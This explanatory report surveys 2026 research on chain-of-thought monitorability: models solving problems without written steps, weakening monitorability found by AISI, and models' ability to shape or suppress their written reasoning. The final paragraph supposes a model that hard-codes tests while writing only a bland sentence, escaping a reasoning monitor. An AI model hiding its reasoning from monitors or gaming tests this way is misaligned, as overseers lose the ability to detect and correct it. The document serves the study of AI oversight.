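Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training affects this ability. They found that it improves as a base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link between this ability and text prediction. Better text prediction therefore makes models more capable in general, but also makes written reasoning less necessary.

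The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. In *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives figures from the report. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

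A model that is able to reason silently may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. Wang and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. They say the same of *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. In March 2026, OpenAI had found controllability to be low across frontier models. *The First Few Tokens Matter* finds that, across 12 models, the relation between controllability and monitorability is also inconsistent and depends on the kind of control and on the evaluation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

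*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and looks for the earliest one that fails. When reasoning is unwritten, a condition fails before the monitor reads anything. Suppose a model decides to hard-code the tests but writes only "I'll write the function now". A monitor could interpret that sentence correctly in any wording and detect every change to its meaning, yet still have no more evidence of the hack than the prompt provides. To catch it, the monitor would need other evidence, such as the program or the model's activations.
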